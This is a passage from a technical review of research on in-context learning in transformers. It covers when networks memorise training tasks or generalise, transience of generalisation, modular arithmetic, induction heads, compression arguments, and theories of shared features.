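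After 10,000 steps, the network memorises when trained on 16 tasks but generalises when trained on 128 or 1,024, so there is a threshold in the number of tasks. With 128 tasks, generalisation is transient, and the network memorises after a million steps. The change is abrupt, with the weight of the memorising predictor rising from under 1% to about 98% between 125,000 and 150,000 steps.

Setting η to zero gives the time to transience:

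N* = [ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

In the example, each eightfold increase in the number of tasks multiplies N* by more than 70. Wurgaft and colleagues call a trend superlinear when N* grows faster than the number of tasks, as it does here. With these values of α and β, a constant loss gap would eventually make N* grow only in proportion to the number of tasks, and the rest of the increase comes from the shrinking gap. If the gap falls to almost nothing, N* becomes so large that generalisation is permanent in practice.

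### How well the formula fits trained networks

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on small transformers in three settings, including the linear regression already described. In the urn setting, a task is an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next ball from those already drawn. The memorising predictor infers which of the training urns the balls came from, while the generalising predictor counts the balls of each type and adds one to every count. In the classification setting, the prompt contains noisy items with labels, and the query is another noisy version of one of them. The generalising predictor copies the label of the prompt item that best matches the query, while the memorising predictor ignores the prompt and uses the labels stored for the training items.

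The experiments covered 72 combinations of prompt length, dimension and network width. For each combination, 11 networks were trained on 4 to 4,096 tasks, and α, β and γ were fitted to 80% of the measurements. The formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions for regression. For urns the mean rank correlation was 0.97, and for classification the mean agreement was 0.92. Removing any one of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without β the penalty for complexity was much too sharp, and without α the predicted memorisation came much too early.

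These scores come from prompts based on training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed separately that performance on unseen tasks rises and falls as expected, but left detailed predictions of answers to those tasks for later work. They also excluded the start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor.

The time to transience grew superlinearly with the number of urns, as predicted, but in the two longest runs the change came later than the formula gave. In those runs, networks trained on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million, compared with 100,000 steps for fewer urns. Networks with a constant learning rate also tended to level off before they had fully memorised their tasks. Lowering the rate during training helped in some runs, though in regression the benefit disappeared when the warm-up lasted 5,000 steps instead of 500.

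As long as ΔL is above zero, the formula implies that every network will eventually memorise. This seems to conflict with the finding by Raventós and colleagues that, above their threshold, more data brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have refuted that finding. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor during training, but faster towards the memorising one. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned only the distance to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues also trained their networks on only 12.8 million prompts, a tenth of the number Raventós and colleagues used, and 512 tasks is well below any threshold measured in the earlier experiments.

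### Transience before and after the formula

Researchers had observed the transience of in-context learning before anyone had a formula for it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on synthetic data that a network could predict correctly either from the prompt or from associations stored in its weights. The ability to use the prompt appeared first and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across several model sizes and datasets. Most researchers had previously assumed that in-context learning would last once it emerged.

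Before Wurgaft and colleagues, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) also proposed a theory with two competing predictors. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, they analysed a simplified model in which a gate chooses between a predictor based on the weights and one based on the prompt. They identified conditions on the training data under which in-context learning emerges and later disappears, and found similar behaviour in a full transformer. Simpler mathematical models can also reproduce part of the pattern. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), with tasks in 10 dimensions and 100 examples per prompt, the training loss falls with either 10 or 100 training tasks, but the loss on unseen tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

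However, the two predictors may not be separate competitors. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that a hybrid strategy, which relied on both the weights and the prompt, replaced in-context learning. The two strategies shared parts of their circuitry, and in the paper's set-up in-context learning could not emerge quickly unless the hybrid was slowly developing too. The formula does not account for this dependence, because it gives each predictor a fixed complexity regardless of what else the network has learned.

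### Modular arithmetic

In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) studied tasks of the form z = ax + by mod 29, where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. Each pair (a, b) defines one task, so there are 29² = 841 tasks. The prompt contains up to 32 examples (x, y, z) but not a or b. The researchers withheld some tasks and some inputs (x, y) from training. Six-layer transformers ended up in one of four phases, depending on the number of training tasks and the share of inputs used. In all four phases, they did well on training tasks with inputs seen in training.

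| Phase | Training tasks, new inputs | Unseen tasks, familiar inputs | Unseen tasks, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| In-distribution generalisation | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Success on unseen tasks began at about 256 training tasks, or 30% of the total. As accuracy on unseen tasks rose, accuracy on the training tasks fell, as one would expect if the network had switched to a rule that ignores the list. With exactly 256 training tasks, the six-layer network first learned to solve unseen tasks, then lost that ability as training continued.

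He and colleagues explain the switch to solving unseen tasks by a lack of capacity: once a model can no longer store all the tasks, it has to work out the task from the prompt. Their six-layer result makes this doubtful. They attribute the model's later loss of this ability to circuits that memorise the tasks and eventually dominate, but a network with no room for 256 tasks could not have developed such circuits. The list of tasks also takes only about 2,500 bits, while the network has roughly 19 million weights.

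At the end of training on 256 tasks, the two-layer network could not solve unseen tasks, the four-layer network could, and the six-layer network had largely switched to memorising. Some four-layer networks also lost the ability, but not when He and colleagues gave them more tasks or a larger share of the inputs. The better result at intermediate depth fits the trade-off account, in which the penalty for complexity is smaller in a more powerful network. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found more memorisation in wider networks.

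#### The rules the networks learned

The successful networks used two methods, neither of which needs a list of tasks. Suppose the hidden task is (2, 3) and the prompt contains the example (1, 4), for which z = 2 + 12 = 14. The query (3, 12) is three times that input, so its answer is 3 × 14 = 42, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 29. He and colleagues call this ratio matching, and it works only if the query is a multiple of an input in the prompt. The second method, modular regression, combines examples. If the prompt also contains (2, 1), for which z = 7, the query (3, 5) is the sum of the two inputs and its answer is 14 + 7 = 21.

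The four-layer network used ratio matching when it had few examples and modular regression when it had about ten or more. The two-layer network used only ratio matching, which limited its accuracy. When the prompt was long, the four-layer network also tolerated wrong answers in about 40% of the examples, whereas a few errors could easily make the two-layer network fail.

In the networks that He and colleagues studied, an attention head arranged the numbers 1 to 28 in circles, ordered by their logarithms. In arithmetic mod 29, each of these numbers is a power of 27, and its logarithm is the exponent. The logarithms of 2 and 3 are 15 and 19, which add up to 34. On a circle with 28 positions, 34 wraps around to 6, the logarithm of 2 × 3. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding their logarithms, which is a rotation around the circle. For pairs of numbers, the head produced a circle made of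 smaller circles. This structure decayed in networks trained on fewer tasks, which could not solve unseen ones.

#### What the formula misses

The networks needed a lot of help to learn these methods. He and colleagues chose training tasks in sets of four that formed rectangles, so that tasks shared a value of a or b. They also put equal numbers of sequences from every task in each batch and used the same inputs for all of them. They could not get the model to train without these special batches. Without these measures, the loss typically stayed near 3.0, not much better than the 3.4 from guessing uniformly among 29 numbers. A rule can therefore be short to write down but very hard to find by training, and the formula does not separate these properties.

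The order of learning raises a more serious problem. In the formula, η can only rise with training as long as memorising gives the lower loss, so a network can go from generalising to memorising but not the other way. In modular arithmetic, He and colleagues describe the opposite order. The network first learns to solve the training tasks and later, if there are enough of them, develops the general solution. In one four-layer run with 256 tasks, it learned six tasks almost immediately and the rest much later. The formula may apply only once both predictors are available, but then it does not explain how the general rule becomes available, which is the difficult part in modular arithmetic.

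Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, studied this delayed learning of the general rule with the same tasks and a six-layer transformer. They estimated epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right weights, by sampling many plausible sets of weights and measuring how much their predictions differed. The uncertainty was lower with more training tasks and dropped sharply at 256 and 512 tasks, where the networks also solved unseen tasks with familiar inputs. Whether they also solved unseen tasks with new inputs depended on the share of inputs used in training and on the method used to approximate the distribution of the weights.

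The drop is a useful sign of generalisation because measuring it does not require the correct answers. It does not explain why the transition happens, so Qchohi and Rossi study a far simpler model, Bayesian linear regression. They prove that delayed generalisation and a delayed peak in uncertainty have the same mathematical cause in that model, but do not extend the proof to transformers.

### Separate circuits for recognising and for generalising

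If two predictors compete during training, we should be able to find them inside a network. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found both in a two-layer transformer trained on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each task was a 10-state chain. A memorising network identifies which training chain produced the sequence, while a generalising network looks up which states have followed the current state earlier in the prompt.

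The generalising circuit is an induction head, a mechanism already known from language models. The first attention layer attaches to each state a copy of the state before it. The second layer then finds positions where this copy matches the current state and retrieves what came next. The memorising circuit encodes each pair of neighbouring states and averages these codes over the whole sequence into one summary vector. A later layer then predicts from this vector and the current state. When Gibson and colleagues transplanted the summary vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network's predictions followed the first chain. This is direct evidence that the network recognises trained tasks as the recognition account describes.

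With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised them without developing an induction head. Above that number, they generalised, and the time before they began to memorise increased steeply with the number of chains. Extrapolating this increase suggests that with about 7,000 chains or more, they would never begin to memorise. A separate extrapolation, based on the share of chains memorised, gives a limit of about 5,000.

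Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race between the circuits. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising the chains takes longer when there are more of them. The circuit that is ahead contributes more to correct predictions, so it receives more of the training signal. Among 64 networks trained on 94 chains with different random seeds, some developed an induction head quickly and others did not develop one within 50,000 steps.

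They tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network learned each predictor. Slowing the learning of the induction head raised the threshold about twofold, and telling the network which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold. The slowdown is particularly informative because it changed which predictor won without changing the architecture, the data, or either predictor's loss or program length. The formula could account for this only through its fitted parameters. At the lower threshold, then, the winning rule is the one the network learns sooner, which need not be the one with the shorter description.

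The upper threshold seems to depend on the model's capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the summary vector into predictions cut the maximum number of chains it could memorise tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs made almost no difference. Retrieving the right probabilities for each chain is therefore harder than telling the chains apart. The formula has no upper threshold, and under it memorisation only happens later and later as the number of chains grows.

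The stripped-down circuit could also do more than memorise. When Gibson and colleagues trained it on enough chains and made the summary vector large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities of a chain, it approximated the generalising predictor without an induction head. So finding a circuit that summarises the task is not enough to show that a network is choosing from a stored list.

### The argument from compression

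A different argument links in-context learning to simplicity through data compression. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, start from prequential coding, a method that encodes each item of a dataset using a prediction based on the items before it. An item with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the whole dataset takes

Σᵢ −log₂ p(dᵢ₊₁ | d₁, …, dᵢ)

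This sum is the loss used to train a transformer on next-item prediction, apart from the base of the logarithm. Training therefore teaches the network to compress its prompts. Good compression requires good predictions after only a few examples, and a rule that fits those examples in an overcomplicated way predicts the next one badly. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that the loss favours simple rules that fit the data.

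Evidence for this comes from a control network trained to predict answers already in its prompt instead of new ones. Given 15 noisy examples of a linear or cubic function, the control network fitted needlessly complex polynomials, while the normally trained network stayed closer to the true curve. With many examples the difference disappeared, as expected under the theory, because large datasets limit overfitting.

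Wurgaft and colleagues cite Elmoznino and colleagues as reaching a similar conclusion, but that work concerns a different kind of simplicity. Elmoznino and colleagues show why the rule that a network infers from one prompt should be simple, whereas the choice between memorising and generalising is about the procedure that infers the rule. The memorising predictor has the lowest possible next-item loss on the training tasks, so it gives the shortest code. The compression argument on its own therefore favours memorising.

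The full compression argument has one more term, the length of the learning procedure, which could reverse this result. The receiver needs the procedure to decode the data, and a procedure that contains a long list of tasks takes many bits to send. Elmoznino and colleagues include this term in their theory and argue that training on many datasets keeps the procedure simple. But the training loss does not contain the term, so something else in training has to penalise the list. Wurgaft and colleagues assume such a penalty in their formula, which does not explain where it comes from. Elmoznino and colleagues also point out that minimising the code length on training tasks does not guarantee a short code for a new one, and suggest a built-in preference for simple learning procedures as a possible remedy.

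### Is complexity measured or fitted?

Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each predictor's complexity, K, without looking at the trained networks. This matters because an account based on complexity would explain little if its proponents could choose the complexities to suit the results. They write each predictor as a short Python program, add any stored data it needs, such as the list of task vectors, and compress the result with four standard compression programs. The smallest file size is their estimate of K. The file for the memorising predictor must grow with the number of tasks, so this method fixes the account's most important prediction in advance.

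The formula does not predict the size of the complexity penalty, because β comes from the fit. Wurgaft and colleagues found that β falls as networks get wider and suggest, reasonably, that larger networks penalise complexity less. File size also does not reflect how hard an operation is for a transformer. In three classification conditions, the programs for the memorising and generalising predictors were nearly the same size when there were few tasks, yet the networks clearly memorised. To get a good fit in these conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the generalising predictor by five. They acknowledge that assuming a simple link between program length and difficulty for a transformer is a crucial limitation.

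This account predicts the direction of the effects better than their size. More tasks should favour the general rule, and longer training should favour memorising once both solutions are available to the network. The location of the boundary between the two depends on numbers taken from the networks.

### Why the alternative is the true rule

Wurgaft and colleagues consider only two predictors, which they chose themselves. The formula can explain why a network uses ridge regression instead of a list of training tasks, but by itself it does not explain why the network learns ridge regression rather than some other simple rule.

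Part of the explanation is that experimenters draw the list of training tasks at random from a wider distribution. If a rule does not depend on which tasks are on the list, its average loss over many such lists equals its loss on the full distribution. The generalising predictor has the lowest possible loss on that distribution, so on average it does at least as well as any other rule that stores nothing about individual tasks. This makes it the best rule for a network that cannot yet exploit the details of a long list. The argument does not show that training can reach this rule, and it assumes that the list is a fair sample of the tasks that matter.

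Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, propose a way for training to produce a general rule without that rule competing against memorised tasks. They analysed kernel regression, a method that fits a weighted combination of fixed functions and, for the kernels they studied, learns simple polynomials before complicated ones. Trained on a finite list of linear tasks, it first learns the average task. It then adds a term of degree three, which multiplies the query by the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples. This is essentially the calculation that one-layer linear attention performs, and it approximates ridge regression. The method needs much more data to learn the higher-degree terms that pull its answers towards individual training tasks.

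In this account, the generalising predictor is a partly learned version of the memorising one. The early terms depend on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, while the later ones depend on finer statistics, such as skewness. A Gaussian distribution is completely described by its mean and covariance, so a model that has learned only these treats the tasks as if they came from a Gaussian. Generalisation can then be transient without any change of strategy, because the model continues to fit the same function in more detail.

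Turnbull and Simon tested the idea with only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. A network that learns only how to combine fixed random features solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion samples. A list of four vectors is very short, so a penalty on program length cannot explain why the network generalised.

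Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks in 8 dimensions and altered the fourth-order statistics of the task vectors, which describe how heavy-tailed their distribution is. With ordinary Gaussian draws, the transformers approached ridge regression and then memorised. When the fourth-order statistic was reduced to 0.3 of its usual value, memorisation began later, and when it was removed, the networks kept generalising until training ended. The number of tasks was the same each time. The altered lists of tasks were also symmetrical, which if anything makes them easier to compress, so file size does not explain the later memorisation.

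The approximation to ridge regression is rough when prompts are short. With L examples in d dimensions, the degree-three term recovers on average a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true task vector, which is only 64% for 16 examples in 8 dimensions. The transformers did better, so they must have learned more than this term. The Laplace experiment of Raventós and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the idea. A learner that learned only the mean and covariance would treat Laplace tasks as Gaussian, which the transformers above the threshold did not seem to do. They must have learned finer statistics that the list shared with the whole Laplace distribution before they learned the details specific to the list.

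## The view that training finds features the tasks share

Several theorists explain in-context learning by arguing that gradient descent aligns a network's weights with directions or patterns that the training tasks share. If a new task uses the same patterns, the examples in the prompt only have to show how it combines them, so a few can be enough.

Suppose every task in a family is a linear function of 1,000 inputs, but the output always depends on the same two. A learner that considers all the inputs needs 1,000 noiseless examples to work out a new task's coefficients, while one that uses only the two relevant inputs needs two examples. Because the same two inputs matter across the whole family, identifying them helps just as much with tasks that never appeared in training.

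On this view, the weights store the parts that tasks are made of, rather than whole tasks as the recognition account holds. If so, a network should solve unseen tasks made of parts it learned in training and fail on other unseen tasks.

Some theorems in this area prove which solution gradient descent reaches. Others only describe the best possible weights or prove that suitable weights exist, and training may never find those weights.

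### Patterns that decide the label

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?*, proved a theorem about what training finds. Their transformer has one layer, with softmax attention followed by ReLU units, and it learns by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small batches of prompts. Each input is the sum of two patterns:

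x = μⱼ + κνₖ

Here μⱼ is one of M₁ relevant patterns, νₖ is one of M₂ irrelevant patterns, and κ is a random number between −½ and ½. All the patterns are orthogonal and have length β. In each task, inputs that contain one relevant pattern are labeled +1, inputs that contain another are labeled −1, and all other inputs get random labels. There are M₁(M₁ − 1) such tasks.

Across the training tasks, each relevant pattern must stand for +1 and for −1 equally often, and these counts must be the same for every pattern. A cycle of tasks meets this condition. In the first task, μ₁ stands for +1 and μ₂ for −1; in the second, μ₂ stands for +1 and μ₃ for −1; and so on until the last task, where the last pattern stands for +1 and μ₁ for −1. With six patterns, the cycle contains six of the 30 possible tasks. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer trained on such a cycle also solves the other 24,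 provided the network, the batches and the prompts are large enough.

The proof tracks the attention scores during training. At the start, an example's score is proportional to the overlap between its input and the query, so examples that share the query's relevant pattern score slightly higher. In a prompt whose task depends on that pattern, these examples always have the same label as the query, and attending to them lowers the loss. Sharing an irrelevant pattern gives no information about the label. Training therefore enlarges the relevant part of both the query and the examples, until each is of order √(log M₁) and the score of a matching example is of order log M₁. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so this advantage becomes a power of M₁, and the attention left for all other examples shrinks faster than 1/M₁.

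The ReLU units then read the label from the matching examples. Li and colleagues proved that a constant fraction of the units align with the average of all the relevant patterns and with one of the two labels. This mechanism doesn't depend on which two patterns a task uses, so it also works for pairs that never occurred together in training.

#### New patterns made from old ones

The theorem also covers tasks with new relevant patterns, μ′ = Σ kᵢμᵢ, as long as the coefficients satisfy

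Σ kᵢ² = 1 and Σ kᵢ ≥ 1

The first condition gives the new pattern the same length as the old ones. New relevant patterns must also be at right angles to one another, and new irrelevant patterns must be combinations of the old irrelevant ones.

The theorem covers a combination of trained patterns only if its coefficients add up to at least 1. It therefore covers (μ₁ + μ₂)/√2, whose coefficients add up to about 1.41, but not (μ₁ − μ₂)/√2, whose coefficients add up to zero. The ReLU units may explain this condition. The overlap between a new pattern and the average of the trained ones is β²/M₁ times the sum of the new pattern's coefficients, so a pattern whose sum is at least 1 activates the units at least as strongly as a trained pattern would.

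Li and colleagues tested the condition on a three-layer version of GPT-2 trained on 24 of the 30 tasks. The network misclassified fewer than 1% of queries when the coefficients added up to at least 1, and did worse when they added up to less. They also compared the one-layer transformer with standard methods that learn each task from the prompt alone, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours. The transformer needed the fewest examples to reach a low error when 40% of the examples were irrelevant to the task, but had no significant advantage when only 20% were. Learning the relevant patterns during training therefore seems to help most when many of the examples in the prompt are irrelevant.

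The set-up makes learning easier than it would be in practice. The initial weights already favour examples that resemble the query, and the features are all at right angles, which real features rarely are. The network also works by copying labels, so it cannot answer a query whose relevant pattern is missing from the prompt.

### Tasks built from common basis functions

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Representations*, removed the need for a matching example. In their setting, every task is a weighted sum of the same m functions:

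y = λ₁f₁(v) + … + λₘfₘ(v)

The basis functions f₁, …, fₘ can be nonlinear, and only the weights λ change from task to task. The inputs come from a fixed list of K items. Every prompt gives noisy outputs for the same first N items, and the network has to predict the outputs for all K items.

Suppose every task has the form y = px + qx², and the prompt gives y₁, the output at x = 1, and y₂, the output at x = 2. The output at x = 3 is then 3y₂ − 3y₁, whatever p and q are. For y = x, this gives 6 − 3 = 3, and for y = x² it gives 12 − 3 = 9. The coefficients 3 and −3 depend on the basis functions, x and x², but not on the task, so a network can store them in its weights and apply them to the outputs in any prompt.

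Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds such coefficients in a one-layer transformer with softmax attention and several attention heads. The gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. After training, the network's predictions for the remaining items approximate ridge regression on the basis functions, which chooses the weights that minimise

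Σᵢ (yᵢ − λ·f(vᵢ))² + mτ|λ|²

where τ is the noise level. This is again a theorem about what training finds. Guo and colleagues (2023) had studied a similar setting, but had shown only that transformers with suitable weights exist.

The proof needs several heads because a single head cannot produce coefficients with different signs, such as 3 and −3. Its attention weights are all positive, and the network multiplies them all by the same number. The convergence guarantee holds if the network has at least as many heads as the prompt has examples and starts from random Gaussian weights.

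The new task can have any weights λ up to a chosen size, including weights outside the support of the training distribution. Unlike Li and colleagues, Yang and colleagues need no condition on the sum of the coefficients. Without noise, this works because the prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt, so a network that predicts each basis function correctly also predicts every combination of them correctly. In an experiment with 20 basis functions and outputs for 30 of 200 items, the error on tasks from a shifted and wider Gaussian fell in parallel with the error on ordinary tasks, although it stayed higher.

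The result is narrower than the term "ridge regression" suggests, because every prompt uses the same fixed list of example inputs. One table of coefficients is therefore enough for all prompts, and the network never has to evaluate a basis function at an input outside the list. In the standard regression experiments, the example inputs change with every prompt, and the network has to calculate a new correction each time.

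### Why the loss stays flat and then drops

When transformers learn to solve tasks in context, the training loss often barely changes for a long time and then falls abruptly. Training on a mixture of tasks shortens this plateau. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau*, by Kim and colleagues, suggests that the network spends the plateau learning a structure the tasks share, and that mixing tasks makes this structure easier to learn.

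Kwon and colleagues tested this hypothesis in a model simple enough to analyse, one layer of linear attention trained on linear tasks. They divided the training tasks into groups. The task vectors in each group had a low-rank Gaussian distribution, meaning that they vary only within a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full space. The subspaces shared some directions and were otherwise at right angles. In one experiment with 15 dimensions, two groups covered eight each and shared four of them, so together they covered 12. For comparison, Kwon and colleagues trained a second network on a single Gaussian that covered the same 12 dimensions evenly, with the same total variance.

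With very long prompts, the average (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ is close to the task vector, and the network only has to pass each of its components on unchanged. In direction i, it multiplies the component by vλᵢ², where λᵢ is the strength of the attention weights in that direction and v is a single number that all directions share. The right value of vλᵢ² is 1. Under gradient descent in infinitely small steps, and up to a constant that sets the time scale, the weights change at the rates

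dλᵢ/dt = sᵢ(1 − vλᵢ²)vλᵢ

dv/dt = Σᵢ sᵢ(1 − vλᵢ²)λᵢ²

where sᵢ is the variance of the training tasks in direction i. Training starts with every λᵢ equal to a small number α, and with v almost as small. Each rate is a product of these small numbers, so at first almost nothing changes, and the loss stays flat.

#### The two phases

A shared direction occurs in both groups, so the training tasks vary twice as much along it as along a direction that belongs to only one group. While the weights are small, the logarithm of λ therefore grows twice as fast in a shared direction as in a group-specific one. Since both start at α, this gives

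λ_specific ≈ √(α · λ_shared)

The network learns the shared directions in the first phase. When vλ² reaches 1 for these directions, it is still only about α/λ_shared for the group-specific ones. In a simulation with α = 0.005, six shared directions and four group-specific ones, vλ² for the group-specific directions is less than 1% of the correct value at that point.

The second phase is much shorter. By then v is large, so the remaining λᵢ can grow exponentially without v having to grow with them. This phase takes time proportional to log(1/α), compared with 1/α for the first. When α is small, the network therefore spends nearly the whole plateau learning the shared directions.

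When Kwon and colleagues trained a linear-attention layer on the 12-dimensional mixture, its error did fall first on tasks from the shared directions, then soon afterwards on tasks from the group-specific directions. They found the same order in a six-layer GPT-2 trained on linear functions of ten inputs and sparse linear functions that used only five of them. The loss began to fall when the network learned the sparse functions, and the network learned the full ones shortly afterwards.

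#### How much of the speed-up the model explains

If κ is the number of shared directions divided by the total number of directions, the ratio of the plateau with two groups to the plateau with a single Gaussian is approximately

(1 + κ)/(1 + √κ)

The ratio is below 1 whenever the groups share some but not all directions. It is lowest at κ ≈ 0.17, where the plateau is 17% shorter. With four shared directions out of 12, the plateau is about 15% shorter.

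This is far too little to explain the drop from over 180,000 steps to 3,200 that Kim and colleagues reported. The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect, and its mechanism is plausible, but something else must produce most of the speed-up. Kim and colleagues' mixture included an easier version of the same task, which the model does not include.

The equations also depend on the tasks only through the variances sᵢ, so a single Gaussian with twice as much variance in the shared directions would produce exactly the same learning curve. In this model, the benefit comes from giving some directions more variance than others, and dividing the tasks into groups is one way to do that.

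The two-phase result concerns what training finds, but its proof is incomplete. Kwon and colleagues assume the square-root relation holds until the end of the first phase, and they use an approximate curve for the last part of that phase. Their simulations closely match the times they derive.

### Success inside the span and failure outside it

The second main result of Kwon and colleagues concerns the trained model's performance on new tasks. It describes the optimal weights, those with the lowest possible training loss, and not the route that training takes to them. For training prompts with n examples, the optimal multiplier for a direction in which the tasks have variance s is

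u = ns / ((n + 1)s + T)

where T is the total variance of the task vectors plus the variance of the noise. If s is above zero, u approaches 1 as the prompts get longer. If s is exactly zero, u is zero for every n. In such a direction, the average (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ contains only sampling error during training, so the network does best to ignore it.

#### A plane in three dimensions

Suppose half the training tasks lie along the first axis of three-dimensional space and half along the second, each with a standard Gaussian coefficient, and there is no noise. The variances along the three axes are ½, ½ and 0, so T is 1. The multiplier along the first two axes is n/(n + 3), which is 0.87 for 20 examples and 0.97 for 100. Along the third, it is zero for any n. With long but finite training prompts, the weights therefore approach the projection onto the plane of the first two axes, which keeps the part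 of a vector inside the plane and removes the rest.

The task (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies in the plane, halfway between the two axes. It has zero probability under the training distribution, yet the network solves it almost perfectly. The task (0.8, 0, 0.6) lies outside the plane. The network treats it as (0.8, 0, 0), so its error is 0.6 times the query's third coordinate. For standard Gaussian queries, the average squared error is 0.36.

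In general, a task vector of length 1 at an angle θ to the plane has a component of length sin θ outside it, and the error is

|w − Pw|² = sin²θ

where P is the projection. The error is 0.25 at 30°, 0.5 at 45° and 1 at 90°, which is as bad as always answering zero. Extra examples in the test prompt cannot help. They make the estimate of the third component more accurate, but the network multiplies that estimate by zero.

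Kwon and colleagues prove more general versions of both results for groups of equal dimension whose subspaces are at right angles. For any number of groups, if the new task vectors come from a subspace made by combining the training subspaces, the error falls to the noise variance, σ². Their result outside the span covers two groups. If the training tasks span q dimensions and the new task vectors come from a q-dimensional subspace tilted by θ away from that span, the error approaches q sin²θ + σ². The factor q appears because a standard Gaussian vector in q dimensions has an average squared length of q.

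The boundary is sharp only if the training tasks have no variance outside the span. If the tasks in the example had a variance of 0.01 in the third direction, the multiplier in that direction would be about 0.5 for training prompts with 100 examples and 0.99 for prompts with 10,000. The theorem therefore takes the variance outside the span to zero before taking the prompt length to infinity. If the limits were taken in the opposite order, the weights would approach the identity matrix and the network would solve every linear task.

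#### Why the theorem may not carry over to larger networks

An ideal Bayesian who knew the training distribution in the example would assume that every task lies on one of the two axes, and would fail on (1, 1, 0)/√2. One-layer linear attention succeeds inside the span partly because its capacity is too limited to represent this assumption. It uses a single matrix for all tasks, and the best matrix depends on the variances and covariances of the training tasks but not otherwise on how they are arranged within the plane. A larger network could in principle learn that tasks occur only on the two axes and become worse at tasks between them.

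That did not happen when Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer GPT-2 for 100,000 steps on two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space. Given long enough prompts, the model's error was close to zero at every angle between the two subspaces. Outside their span, the error rose with the angle, as the formula predicts. They conclude that this limit is fundamental to in-context learning, but one architecture trained on one kind of task is weak evidence for so general a claim. Given the earlier findings on transience, it is also unclear whether the model would still succeed between the subspaces after much longer training.

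Larger networks, too, can fail on new tasks that lie in the span of their training tasks. Even a narrow cap on a sphere contains vectors that span the entire space, yet the networks that Goddard and colleagues trained on tasks from small caps failed on tasks outside them.

Kwon and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on nonlinear functions. Each training task was a multiple of just one of three cosine functions, but the network had a low error on combinations of the three. The same was true of three Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs. When every training task was a multiple of the same function, the error increased as the other functions made up more of the test task. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, whose transformers learned single sine functions but failed on most sums of two unless training had included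 sums. Both sets of test functions lay in the span of the training functions, so being in the span does not determine whether a nonlinear transformer will succeed.

### Nonlinear families with few underlying dimensions

Shared features should matter most when tasks look complicated but differ in only a few respects. Oko and colleagues (2024) studied this case for single-index functions, y = g(β·x), whose output depends on the input only through one weighted sum. The function g can be nonlinear, and the directions β all lie in one low-dimensional subspace. According to *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2026), they proved that training by gradient descent can find the shared subspace, and that the number of examples a new task needs then depends on the dimension of the subspace instead of the number of input variables.

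Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with quadratic functions of five variables, which in general have 21 coefficients. They trained one transformer on the full family and another on a two-dimensional subspace of it, without giving the second transformer a description of the subspace. They then tested both transformers, and ridge regression on all 21 coefficients, on new tasks from the subspace. The table gives the average squared errors.

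| Examples in the prompt | Transformer trained on the full family | Transformer trained on the subspace | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

With four examples, the network trained on the subspace was far more accurate than ridge regression with 16. But it did not learn the subspace perfectly. Its error levelled off at about 0.016, whereas a learner that knew the subspace exactly could solve a task from two noiseless examples.

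#### A bound for families without a basis

Shi and colleagues also developed a theory for families that need not have a linear basis. They measure a family's complexity by the number of anchor functions needed to place one within distance r of every task. If this number grows no faster than r^(−d_f) as r shrinks, they call d_f the family's intrinsic dimension. In a two-dimensional family, for example, halving r takes about four times as many anchors.

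Their predictor compares the examples with each anchor function hₗ and averages the anchors' answers to the query:

prediction = Σₗ pₗhₗ(x_query), with pₗ proportional to exp(−M · |f − hₗ|²)

The construction uses the examples to estimate the squared distance between the new task f and each anchor, and the constant M determines how strongly the average favours the nearest anchors. The memorising predictor has the same form, with training tasks in place of anchors. The construction therefore works by recognition, despite its emphasis on shared structure. It can handle unseen tasks because, in a family with few dimensions, a manageable number of anchors is enough for every task to have one nearby.

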